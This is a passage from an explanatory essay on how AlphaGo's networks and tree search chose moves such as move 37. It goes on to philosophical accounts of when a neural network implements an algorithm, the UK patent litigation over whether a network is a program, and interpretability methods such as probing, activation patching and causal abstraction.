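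The network's first layer reaches two lines in each direction and each later layer adds one more, so the number for a move can depend only on what the planes hold within 13 lines of it. A ladder can run further, but the ladder planes record its result at the point where the move would be played.

### Learning from people, then from self-play

Silver and colleagues trained the network on 28.4 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an online Go server. Each training step adjusted the weights to raise the probability of the move the person had played. The researchers kept another million positions for testing. Their most accurate version predicted the human move in 57.0% of these, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system from another group.

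That version was a larger network that averaged its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took about 55 milliseconds per position. In matches, AlphaGo used a smaller version that took about 5 milliseconds and was right 55.4% of the time. Speed mattered more than the extra accuracy inside the search. AlphaGo with the slow version won only 5% of its games against AlphaGo with the fast one.

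Silver and colleagues also trained versions with fewer input planes and had them play against the match version, both on their own and inside AlphaGo's search.

| Planes | Human moves predicted | Games won without search | Games won with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: stones and a constant | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
| 12: also how recently each stone arrived | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
| 20: also liberties | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
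| 48: also captures, ladders and the rest | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

The last row is the match version itself, so it wins half its games by definition. Adding the liberties made no difference to how well the network predicted people's moves, but the network won more games with them. A network could in principle work out liberties from the stones alone, but the hand-written code seems to have supplied something this network had not fully learned in training.

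A network trained in this way predicts what a person would play, which isn't always the move most likely to win. The researchers therefore made a copy and trained it further by having it play against earlier versions of itself. If the copy won a game, training made the moves it had played more probable, and if it lost, less probable. The winner of a game may have played some bad moves, which training would also make more probable, but over 1.28 million games such errors largely average out. After this training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. It chose each move with one forward pass and no tree search, yet it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

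### Two ways to rate a position

The self-play network then helped produce training data for the value network. The researchers had first trained the value network on complete human games, but it memorized the results. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same winner, so the data contained far fewer independent examples than positions. The average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then generated more than 30 million new games and took a single position from each. After training on these positions, the network had an error of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data.

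The value network has almost the same layers as the policy network, but it outputs a single number between −1 (a sure loss) and +1 (a sure win). This number estimates who would win if the self-play network played both sides from that position, which may differ from who would win with perfect play.

AlphaGo also rates positions with rollouts, in which it quickly plays the game to the end and checks who won. A separate rollout policy picks the moves. It has only one layer of trained weights, which it applies to small patterns of stones and a few hand-made features. It predicts only 24.2% of human moves, but it needs about 2 microseconds per move, while the policy network needs a few milliseconds.

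### Tree search, step by step

AlphaGo combines these parts using Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of positions that starts from the current one, and each branch is a move. For every move in the tree, the program stores the policy network's probability for it (P), the number of times the search has visited it, and the average rating of the positions it led to (Q). The program repeats four steps until its time for the turn runs out.

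1. Selection: from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, where score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move). It does the same at the next position, and the next, until it reaches the edge of the tree. The constant c sets how strongly the search explores moves it has rarely visited.
2. Expansion: if the search has visited a move at the edge often enough, the program adds the position after it to the tree and runs the policy network on it to get P for each legal move there. The threshold was 40 visits in the published settings, though the program adjusted it as it ran.
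3. Evaluation: the value network rates the position at the edge, a rollout plays it to the end, and the program averages the two results. If the value network returns 0.2 and the rollout ends in a loss, the rating is (0.2 − 1)/2 = −0.4.
4. Backing up: the program adds one visit to every move on the path and includes the new rating in its Q, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. A move with four visits and a Q of 0.30 would fall to 0.16 after a rating of −0.4.

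AlphaGo then plays the most visited move rather than the one with the highest Q, because a move with few visits can have a high average by luck. If the two differ, the program searches for longer. It resigns when it estimates that its chance of winning is below 10%.

The probabilities in the tree come from the network trained on human games, even though the self-play copy is the stronger player. AlphaGo played better this way, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while self-play training optimizes for the single best one.

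### A move the policy network rated low

Suppose c = 1 and the search has made 100 visits in all, divided between two moves.

| Move | P | Q | Visits | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.60 × 10 / 81 = 0.074 | 0.574 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.58 | 20 | 0.05 × 10 / 21 = 0.024 | 0.604 |

The policy network gave A twelve times the probability of B, so the search began by visiting A far more often. But B has had better results and now has the higher score, so the next simulation goes to B. If both Q values stayed the same, B would overtake A in visits after a total of about 185, and would have about 770 of the first 1,000. AlphaGo would then play B, even though the policy network had given it a probability of only 5%. In a real search the Q values keep changing, and B's score could drop if the program found a good reply to it.

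The choice of c also affects which move the search visits. AlphaGo used c = 5 in its October 2015 match with Fan Hui, the European champion. With that value, A would score 0.870 and B 0.699, and the search would keep visiting A for some time before turning to B.

Silver and colleagues measured what each part of AlphaGo contributes by removing parts and having the resulting versions play in a tournament. The ratings below use the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

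| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo, on one machine | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without rollouts | 2177 |
| With simple patterns in place of the policy network | 2077 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1517 |

The strongest rival program in the tournament, Crazy Stone, had a rating of 1929. Search therefore raised AlphaGo from well below Crazy Stone to far above it. But the search depended on good position ratings and move probabilities, since replacing the policy network with simple patterns lowered AlphaGo's rating by more than 800 points. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 while evaluating thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

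### Move 37

A later version of AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 and won four games out of five. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone just beneath a lone white one, on the fifth line from the edge. Hassabis recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, said in the American Go E-Journal that it surprised him. Metz (2016) reported in *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go* that Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him that it was creative.

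After the match, Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing this move at 1 in 10,000, "based on our data". The number probably came from the policy network, because that network learned to estimate what a person would play. If so, the move entered the search with a P of about 0.0001.

The search must have overcome the move's low P, since AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. The selection formula allows this because an unvisited move's bonus grows as the program visits other moves. With c = 5 and a P of 0.0001, the bonus is 0.05 after 10,000 visits to other moves and 0.5 after a million. Eventually the bonus is large enough for the program to try the move. If the ratings are good, Q rises and the low P matters less.

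In one sense, AlphaGo chose move 37 because simulations that started with it turned out well enough for the search to keep returning to it. The program can also record much more about a decision. For a move in an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues show the ratings from the value network and from the rollouts, the policy network's probabilities, each move's share of the visits and the continuation AlphaGo expected. Fan Hui replied with a different move, but said afterwards that he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted. DeepMind later published commentaries on all five games against Lee that include the program's assessments at the time, as reported in American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016). At one point in the fifth game, DeepMind's *Challenge Match* gives AlphaGo a 56% chance of winning and shows lines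 of play it would have recommended.

A Go teacher would give a different kind of reason, such as what the stone was for. These records don't include such a reason, because they contain the value network's ratings but not what led to them. Hassabis calls the move a display of "incredible foresight" because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. The search had probably not looked that far ahead. More likely, the value network gave higher ratings to positions with a stone like this one, for reasons that are somewhere in its weights.

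Other evidence suggests that the move was good but doesn't explain why. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo's analysis rated highest a line that made one other exchange first and then played the same move. The low probability by itself shows only that the move was unusual. Google gave the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for move 78 of the fourth game, which won Lee that game against AlphaGo.

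### What AlphaGo Zero and KataGo changed

The original AlphaGo's policy network never learned from the results of the search. If the search found that a move with a P of 0.05 was the best one, P would still be 0.05 the next time the same position arose. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes DeepMind's next version, which learned from its search results and used no human games. This version, AlphaGo Zero, has one network with two outputs, for policy and value, and uses no rollouts.

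AlphaGo Zero starts with random weights and plays against itself, running a tree search before every move. Training then pushes the policy output towards each move's share of visits in the search, and the value output towards the result of the game. In the example above, move B received 770 of 1,000 visits, so training would push its P from 0.05 towards 0.77. A better network makes the next search stronger, which provides better examples to learn from.

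Learning through self-play takes a great deal of computing. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes KataGo, a program that learns the same way but needs much less. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method, after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, equivalent to one processor running for about 1.4 years. ELF OpenGo's training was equivalent to one processor running for about 74 years.

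Several changes to the training reduced the computation it needed. A game provides many examples of good and bad moves but only one final result, so the value output learns more slowly than the policy output. KataGo therefore runs a full search on only a quarter of its turns and learns only from those positions. It searches briefly on the other turns, which lets it finish more games. Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board. If the network misjudges one corner, the ownership errors are in that corner, whereas the game's result alone doesn't show where the mistake was.

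KataGo's network also has layers that take averages and maxima over the whole board and pass them to every point. This is useful in a ko, a position in which the players could capture and recapture single stones forever if the rules didn't forbid recapturing immediately. A player who wants to recapture first makes a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. The best move in one corner can therefore depend on the threats available in another, and purely local filters need many layers to carry that information across the board.

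At the start of each full search during self-play, KataGo adds random noise to P, so that it sometimes tries moves its network rates as very unlikely. It leaves the noise out of the brief searches. The idea comes from DeepMind's AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi. Wu also brought back some hand-made input features, which AlphaZero had not used, and he found that they still made learning noticeably faster.

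### A written algorithm that consults learned functions

AlphaGo's tree search is an algorithm. Anyone with the stored values of P, Q and the visit counts could check by hand why a simulation took one branch rather than another. The search would also run unchanged with other networks, or with any functions that return a probability for each move and a rating for each position, although it might play badly. Silver and colleagues point out that basic forms of this search approach perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit.

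AlphaGo had only seconds or minutes per move, so its strength depended heavily on the networks' outputs. The self-play network could beat Pachi without any tree search, helped only by written code that had already worked out the ladders. The search procedure specifies when to run the networks and how to use their outputs, but it doesn't settle whether the networks' own steps can be described as anything beyond multiplying, adding and applying ReLUs.

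AlphaGo Zero's training pushes its network to produce in one forward pass roughly the result that a search reached by running the network hundreds of times. One pass is far too short to contain hundreds of others, so the network must approximate the result using different steps from the search.

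## What would make it true that a network implements an algorithm?

AlphaGo Zero's network takes some steps in place of a search, and saying that those steps amount to a particular algorithm means claiming that the network implements that algorithm. Philosophers disagree about what would make that claim true, and their accounts can give different answers about the same network.

*Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) gives a small example. Suppose a network learns to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might compute 2x + 2, doubling the input and then adding 2. It might compute 2(x + 1), adding 1 and then doubling the sum. Or it might have memorized the four answers. The first two procedures return the same output for every number, so we can't tell from the network's function which of them it implements.

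### Parts that match the steps

According to Morrison, philosophers and mechanistic interpretability researchers usually hold that a network implements an algorithm when it has parts that correspond to the algorithm's steps. On this view, a network that implements 2(x + 1) must have a part that corresponds to x + 1, and one that implements 2x + 2 must have a part that corresponds to 2x. Morrison cites *Computation in Physical Systems* (2021), an encyclopedia survey by Gualtiero Piccinini and Corey Maley, for the philosophical version. The simplest philosophical account requires only that a system's physical states map to the states of a computation and follow one another in the order the computation prescribes.

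That requirement is too easy to meet. When both inputs are on, the algorithm of the XOR network that counts its inputs goes through three states: the count is 2, the excess over one is 1, and the output is 0. A rock warming in the sun is in three slightly different physical states at 9:00, 9:01 and 9:02. If we let the first stand for "the count is 2", the second for "the excess is 1" and the third for "the output is 0", the rock has gone through the algorithm's states in order.

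Hilary Putnam used a construction of this kind in *Representation and Reality* (1988) to argue that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them). John Searle similarly claimed in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. If they are right, a fraud network implements every algorithm, and so does any ordinary object, such as a desk.

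David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the mapping must also hold for states the system could have been in but wasn't. If only one input had been on, the count would have been 1 and the output 1. We can check this in the network by switching off x₂, which lowers h₁ to 1 and h₂ to 0 and makes the output 1. No change to the rock corresponds to switching off an input, because we made up the mapping for a single run.

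Chalmers found this condition still too weak. A device with a clock and a dial can satisfy it for any automaton that takes no input, because each dial setting starts its own series of states, which we can label afterwards. He therefore also required that separate components of the computation's state correspond to separate parts of the system, as the count and the excess do in the network. Searle had conceded that a tighter definition might exclude the wall, but he still held that something is a computation only relative to somebody who interprets it as one.

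Piccinini has defended a different restriction, that a system computes only if computing is its function. This rules out rocks and walls. It doesn't help much in choosing among algorithms for a network, because the function of a fraud network is to score payments, and many algorithms would do that.

### How cheap mappings come back

In a trained network, a quantity such as a count may be spread over many units, so researchers define a part broadly. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, include anything that can be defined mathematically from the activations or weights, such as a direction in the space of possible activations. They trained 100 small networks to compute 2x + 2, then looked for the intermediate values x + 1 and 2x. Weighted sums of the activations in any hidden layer gave both values perfectly. Each value is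 just the input shifted or rescaled, so this is unsurprising, but it means that finding a value in the activations doesn't show that the network uses it.

Chalmers's condition doesn't separate these two algorithms either, unless we limit how a part may encode a value. Suppose a hidden unit holds t = x + 1 and the output is 2t. The obvious reading is that the network computes 2(x + 1), but we can also read it as computing 2x + 2 if we say that the unit stores 2x in a code, which we decode by computing 2t − 2. When x is 3, t is 4, which decodes to 6, and the output is 6 + 2 = 8. Both readings also fit any change we could make to the unit. For example, if we force t to be 10, whatever the input, the output is 20, which equals both 2 × 10 and the decoded value, 18, plus 2.

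We could allow codes to rescale a value but not to shift it. This would rule out the reading in terms of 2x, because when x is 0, 2x is 0 but t is 1. Some such limit seems reasonable, but justifying it takes an argument beyond the network's arithmetic.

The parts account does better when two algorithms keep different information. A code can recover which input was on from the comparing network's hidden units, but no code, however complex, can recover it from the counting network's, so the two XOR networks differ in their parts. This is also the account that researchers have turned into experiments, using a formal relation called causal abstraction.

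Its main practical weakness is that the parts have been hard to find. Morrison wrote in 2024 that interpretability researchers had explained only a handful of circuits, on a few tasks in a few networks. He suspects most networks may not have the parts at all.

### Judging by inputs and outputs

Many researchers judge a network by its outputs, including those for inputs that weren't in its training data, rather than by looking for parts inside it. Morrison mentions studies of whether networks can infer that A ranks above C given that A ranks above B and B above C, and whether they can combine familiar elements in new ways.

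Testing more inputs can distinguish rival procedures if they give different answers somewhere. A network that had only memorized four answers would be unlikely to return 202 for an input of 100, and the two XOR networks gave different answers when both inputs were 0.5. But 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) are equal for every number, so testing more inputs can't distinguish them. Psychologists can also measure how long people take to answer, but timing doesn't help here because a plain network does the same multiplications for every input.

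Even if two procedures never differ in their outputs, which one the network uses matters to someone who wants to change it, though it seems not to matter to someone who only wants to run it. Raising the added constant by 1 increases every output by 2 if the network implements 2(x + 1), but by only 1 if it implements 2x + 2. Morrison and his coauthors also object that on the behavioral account an algorithm is merely a compressed description of the input-output mapping. In Marr's terms, the middle level would then be no different from the top one.

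### Judging by what the network learns next

Morrison proposes a third account, on which a network's algorithm depends on how quickly it learns other tasks. The idea comes from research on transfer, which occurs when people or networks learn a task faster because they can reuse something from an earlier one. He compares an algorithm's constants to knobs. The fewer constants training has to change, the sooner the network should learn the new task.

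| If the network now implements | Changes needed for 4x + 2 | Changes needed for 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2(x + 1) | 2, giving 4(x + ½) | 1, giving 4(x + 1) |
| Four memorized answers | 4 | 4 |

A network that learns 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4 would therefore count as implementing 2x + 2, and one that learns 4x + 4 faster would count as implementing 2(x + 1). A network that memorized its answers should learn both equally fast.

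Morrison and colleagues tested this on the 100 networks mentioned above, which differed only in their random starting weights. Each had one input, hidden layers of eight, four and eight units, and one output. Once a network had learned 2x + 2 for inputs between −50 and 50, the researchers trained it further on six pairs of new tasks: 4x + 2 and 4x + 4, 8x + 2 and 8x + 8, and so on up to 20x + 2 and 20x + 20. They counted a network as faster on one task of a pair if its loss was lower on that task for more than 60% of the training batches they compared. They assigned it an algorithm if it was consistently faster on either the tasks that add 2 or the tasks whose constant equals the slope, in at least five of the six pairs.

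By this test, 13 networks implemented 2x + 2, 54 implemented 2(x + 1), and the other 33 fitted neither. If each pair were a coin flip, a network would have about a 22% chance (2 × 7/64) of reaching five out of six, so about 22 networks would be classified instead of 67. When the researchers added two more pairs and repeated the test on every possible set of six pairs, the classifications agreed about 85% of the time on average.

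The coin-flip comparison is weaker than it looks because the pairs are so similar to one another. A network that learns 8x + 8 more easily than 8x + 2 will probably also learn 10x + 10 more easily than 10x + 2, whatever the reason. The two tasks within a pair are also nearly the same. With inputs spread evenly over the range, a network that computes exactly 2x + 2 starts with an average squared error of about 3,333 on 4x + 2 and 3,337 on 4x + 4. The experiment gives good evidence that networks that compute the same function differ in some stable way, but it is harder to say whether they differ in algorithm.

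Other methods didn't detect it. The two groups of networks were about equally accurate, both within the training range and far outside it. Their activations were no more alike within a group than between groups, and their weights were only slightly more alike. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict a network's category from its 101 weights. Its best accuracy over 100 attempts was 65%, compared with about 54% for always guessing the largest category.

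Morrison and colleagues also applied the method to images. They divided four shapes, such as squares and circles, into two groups and trained 60 convolutional networks on a task that depended on the grouping. A network could detect a whole group at once or detect each shape separately. A network that detects whole groups should be slow to learn a new grouping, because it has to separate shapes it had been treating alike. By this test, 29 networks detected whole groups and 24 detected shapes separately, though again neither the activations nor the weights clearly showed the difference. With three-dimensional shapes, the numbers were 20 and 36.

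### When the learning rule decides

Morrison's account implies, strangely, that a network's algorithm depends on its learning rule and its training data. Morrison and colleagues illustrate the dependence on the learning rule with a handmade network that has only two weights. It multiplies x by 2, multiplies a constant 1 by 2, and adds the results. Anyone looking at its parts would say that it implements 2x + 2. Under ordinary gradient descent, it learns 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, because 4x + 2 requires changing only one weight. So on Morrison's account, too, it implements 2x + 2.

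The researchers then added a penalty to the learning rule for any difference between the two weights. For 4x + 4, both weights should be 4, so there is no penalty. For 4x + 2, they should be 4 and 2, and the penalty pulls them toward each other. The network now learns 4x + 4 faster than 4x + 2, so on the learning account it implements 2(x + 1), even though its weights are the same as before.

The parts account implies that the method is wrong here. Alternatively, one can accept the method's result and hold that a network may implement an algorithm even if none of its parts correspond to the algorithm's steps. Morrison and colleagues present this choice as an open dilemma. They also allow a compromise, in which researchers use learning speeds to sort networks into groups and later find the parts that explain the grouping. Morrison argues elsewhere that the dependence on learning rules and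 data is less objectionable than it first appears.

For the bank's customer, it seems quite objectionable. Suppose two banks run identical copies of a fraud network but plan to retrain them with different learning rules. Both copies do the same arithmetic on a payment and return the same score, but on Morrison's account they could still have different algorithms, solely because of training that hasn't happened yet. The customer wants to know what steps led to the score, and future training played no part in those. Learning speed looks more promising as evidence about a network's procedure than as a definition of it. Even as evidence, it has limits. The method can't be used on a system that can't learn, and the researchers note that large language models might need too much retraining for it to be practical.

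### Doubts about whether there is an algorithm at all

Morrison traces a longer tradition of writers who doubt that algorithms are the right way to understand networks. He and his coauthors describe some of them as treating algorithms like Ptolemy's earth-centered astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well but was wrong about why they moved. Most of these writers were thinking about brains and connectionism, an approach that explains thought using artificial neural networks instead of rules for manipulating symbols.

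Patricia Churchland, in *Neurophilosophy* (1986), and Paul Churchland, in *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), opposed the idea that thinking consists of applying rules to sentence-like symbols. Paul Churchland described a network's activations as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Training adjusts the weights so that similar inputs end up close together in this space. On this view, a network detects fraud by placing a payment near earlier frauds, without applying a rule such as "block large purchases at night".

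The Churchlands still accepted that networks compute, because each layer turns one list of numbers into another. They objected mainly to sentence-like rules. A network can have both a geometric description and an algorithmic one. For example, the counting network would still be counting if we plotted its hidden activations as points on a plane.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson, in *Connectionism and the Philosophy of Psychology* (1996), accepted that a mind has structured representations but denied that exact rules govern how one leads to another. They argued that any rule stated in terms of what the representations mean will have exceptions, and that we can't list them all in advance. The underlying arithmetic can still be exact. Programmers often write heuristics, so one could object that a rule with exceptions can be part of an algorithm. Horgan and Tienson's answer depends on there being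 no manageable list of the exceptions. Lillicrap and Kording's later doubts about explaining trained networks rest on a similar worry about length.

An algorithm works on things that stand for something, such as a count. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued that many of the intermediate states people call representations in neural networks merely respond to one thing and cause another, much as a doorbell's wire carries a current when someone presses the button. We can explain how the bell works without saying that the wire represents a visitor. To answer Ramsey, one has to show that treating an activation as a count explains something that the chain of causes alone does not. This is fairly easy for the counting network, because treating the activation as a count lets us predict what will happen if we change the last weight. For a unit in the middle of a fraud network,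 perhaps nobody knows what the activation would stand for.

Paul Smolensky took a middle position in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). He compared rules stated in symbols to Newton's mechanics, which is an excellent approximation to the exact laws of quantum physics in many conditions. A network may behave almost as if it followed a rule, but its behavior can be described exactly only in terms of units and weights. GPT-4's uneven letter counting fits this view well. Smolensky's view leaves open how close the approximation has to be before we can say that a network implements the rule.

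Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticized connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They pointed out that people who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A system that builds sentences from reusable symbols explains this easily, because it uses the same parts and the same rule for both. They argued that a network without such structure can't explain the pattern, while a network with it is just another way of implementing a symbolic system. In the second case, the network does have an algorithm, which is the symbolic one.

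Smolensky answered that a network can combine symbols into a single pattern of activations without keeping each one in its own place. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that symbols that aren't separately present can't cause anything. More recently, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network on many small tasks that required it to combine made-up words in new ways, and it generalized about as systematically as people did. This makes it hard to argue that networks can't behave systematically. But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why people must be systematic, and making a network systematic through special training doesn't explain that. The result is also about behavior, so it doesn't show whether the network built its answers out of reusable parts.

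### A network in the patent courts

In the UK, judges had to decide whether a trained network is a program, because patent law excludes "a program for a computer ... as such". Emotional Perception AI had applied to patent a system that recommends music likely to produce an emotional response similar to that of a given track. One network places tracks on a kind of map according to how people describe them. A second places the same tracks according to measurable properties, such as speed and loudness. Training adjusts the second network until the distances between its tracks match those in the first. It can then find emotionally similar music from the sound alone.

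According to Stephenson Harwood's *Computer implemented inventions*, Emotional Perception AI argued that a program consists of if-then statements that a human programmer has defined, and that weights are not such statements. The patent office refused the company's application in 2022, but the High Court sided with the company. Mann (2023), in *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*, treated the question as one about where the computer is and where the program is.

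Engineers can build a network as a physical device or simulate it in software on an ordinary computer. The patent office had conceded that a physical network runs no program that the exclusion would cover. Mann reasoned that a simulated network does the same thing at a level above the software that supports it. People wrote that software, but the network had arrived at its own weights, so it wasn't running code that a human had given it. The only program he found was the one that trained the network. He still considered a physical network a computer, since a computer is defined by what it does with data, not by running programs.

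A finite list of definite steps is no less definite because a training procedure produced it, so Mann's reasoning, which makes authorship decisive, is odd for a question about algorithms. The contrast with if-then statements is also weaker than it sounds, because a ReLU is an if-then statement that passes the total on if it is above 0 and otherwise outputs 0.

The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2024. It defined a program as "a set of instructions for a computer to do something" and held that a network's weights fit this definition whether or not a person chose them. This is plausible because weights can be installed much like software. As Birss (2024) explains in *Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks v Emotional Perception AI Limited*, one can extract the weights from a trained network and load them into an untrained one with the same layout, which can then do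 the task without training. However, many numbers affect what a machine does without being instructions in any ordinary sense. If a shop changes a price in its database, the till computes a different total, but most people would call the price data rather than an instruction.

According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of its February 11, 2026 judgment in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents*, the judges unanimously treated a network as a set of instructions for manipulating data in a particular way to produce a desired result. They reasoned that a network is a program for a computer, rather than a piece of hardware, because people can run the same network on many kinds of machine. They didn't limit the word "computer" to digital machines.

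The judges located the program in the network as a whole, including the links between its units, its weights and its activation functions. This avoids the trouble with the price list, because the weights are instructions only in combination with the arithmetic that uses them. According to IPPT's *Artificial Neural Networks are “programs for computers”* (2026), a law reporter's summary, the judges saw no reason for the law to distinguish instructions created by a person from those created by a computer. They applied this even to a network whose weights are permanently fixed in a circuit. *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), by 8 New Square, the chambers of the company's barristers, adds that the court rejected the Court of Appeal's broader reasoning, which might have covered a range of other technologies.

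The company nevertheless won its appeal. The judges held that its claim wasn't for a program "as such", because the network has to run on some hardware. They sent the application back to the patent office to consider the remaining requirements. The office refused it again on October 1, 2026, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert.

The Supreme Court endorsed a description of a network as a model that takes in numbers, applies weights, biases and activation functions, and outputs numbers layer by layer. This describes the forward pass with its weights filled in, and in that sense every network trivially has an algorithm. By this standard, each of Morrison's 100 networks contains a program, including the 33 his test could not classify. A judge could conclude this without choosing between 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1).

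## Can an experiment show which algorithm a network implements?

A researcher who wants to know how a network works has to choose between algorithms that give the same outputs, such as 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1). Researchers can record and change any activation in a network, so evidence is easy to collect but harder to interpret. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, they have to assume something about how the network stores the algorithm's intermediate values, and much of the current dispute is about which assumptions are reasonable.

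### Reading activations with a probe

The simplest tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. Suppose researchers run a fraud network on thousands of payments, record the activations of one layer, and train a probe to predict whether each payment took place at night. If the probe also predicts accurately on new payments, the activations contain that information.

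A network may not use the information a probe finds in its activations. For example, we could add a third hidden unit, h₃ = max(0, x₁), to the XOR network that counts its inputs, and give it a weight of 0 to the output. A probe could then detect from the hidden layer whether x₁ is on, but h₃ doesn't affect the output. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues used a small network with this kind of unused information to argue that probes show only correlation. Researchers have to change a network's activations to find out what information it uses.

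### Swapping activations between runs

In activation patching, researchers run the network on one input and save some of its activations. They then run it on a second input, replace the corresponding activations with the saved ones, and let the forward pass continue. If the output changes, those activations matter, at least for this pair of inputs.

To show that the activations stand for a particular variable, one must also use the algorithm to predict what the new output should be. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network receives three numbers, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z, and that a group of units, L, holds S.

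For the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we replace S with 9 in the run on (1, 2, 3), the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. So if the hypothesis is right, copying L's activations from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) must make the network output 12.

If the output stays at 6, L holds nothing that the later layers use to compute the sum. If it is 15, L carries all three numbers. A wild output, such as 40, would mean that the later layers don't treat the copied activations as the hypothesis predicts. Even 12 isn't conclusive, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3). The output would also be 12 if L held x + z or y + z. Copying from a run on (2, 4, 7) instead separates all the cases:

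| What L carries | Output of the run on (1, 2, 3) after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the later layers use | 6 |
| x | 7 |
| y | 8 |
| x and y | 9 |
| z | 10 |
| x and z | 11 |
| y and z | 12 |
| All three | 13 |

An output of 9 fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that the network has already done the first addition. L might hold x and y separately, and a later layer might add them. One way to check is to compare L's activations on (1, 5, 3) and (2, 4, 3), which should be identical if L keeps only the sum.

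### Causal abstraction

Researchers call a swap of this kind an interchange intervention. The theory behind it is causal abstraction, which requires that changing the network and changing the algorithm have matching effects:

translate(network after a change) = algorithm after the translated change

Here "translate" turns activations into values of the algorithm's variables. If the equation holds for every pair of inputs and every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In the strictest version, each variable has its own group of units, the groups don't overlap, and some units may belong to no group.

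Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, in a test full of words like "every" and "not". A network built on the language model BERT was right 88% of the time, and a simpler network was right 46% of the time. Using swaps, the researchers found an approximate version of the structure of a logical algorithm in the BERT network but not in the simpler one.

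The strict version usually fails, because training tends to spread each variable over many units that also carry other variables. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers of the same length. They swap some of the new numbers and convert the list back into activations. The simplest useful map is a rotation. With two units, for example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one number proportional to the sum of the activations and another proportional to their difference.

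Distributed alignment search finds the map by gradient descent, adjusting it until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm prescribes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that decides whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. A search among groups of units didn't find this algorithm, but a rotation was enough to reveal it.

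### When the map does the algorithm's work

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't say how complicated the map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit, researchers can match any network that performs a task perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
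2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right output for every input.

The counting network violates the second assumption because its hidden activations are the same whichever single input is on. But Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost always satisfy that assumption if one ignores rounding. They concede that the third assumption can fail in theory, but it seems to hold for language models in practice.

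A small example shows how a map can create a match. Suppose one layer of an adding network has three activations: a = x + y, z itself, and t, a leftover copy of y. The later layers output a + z and ignore t, so this network adds x and y first. We can still claim that it first computes R = y + z if we use a map that turns the activations into R = z + t, x = a − t, and t.

For (1, 2, 3), the activations are a = 3, z = 3 and t = 2, so R is 5 and x is 1. For (2, 4, 7), R is 11. We replace the 5 with 11 and convert back, which gives z = 11 − 2 = 9 and a = 1 + 2 = 3. The network then outputs 12, which equals x + R. The same holds for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%, even though the network never computes y + z. The map adds y and z when it converts the activations, and then changes z to produce the required answer.

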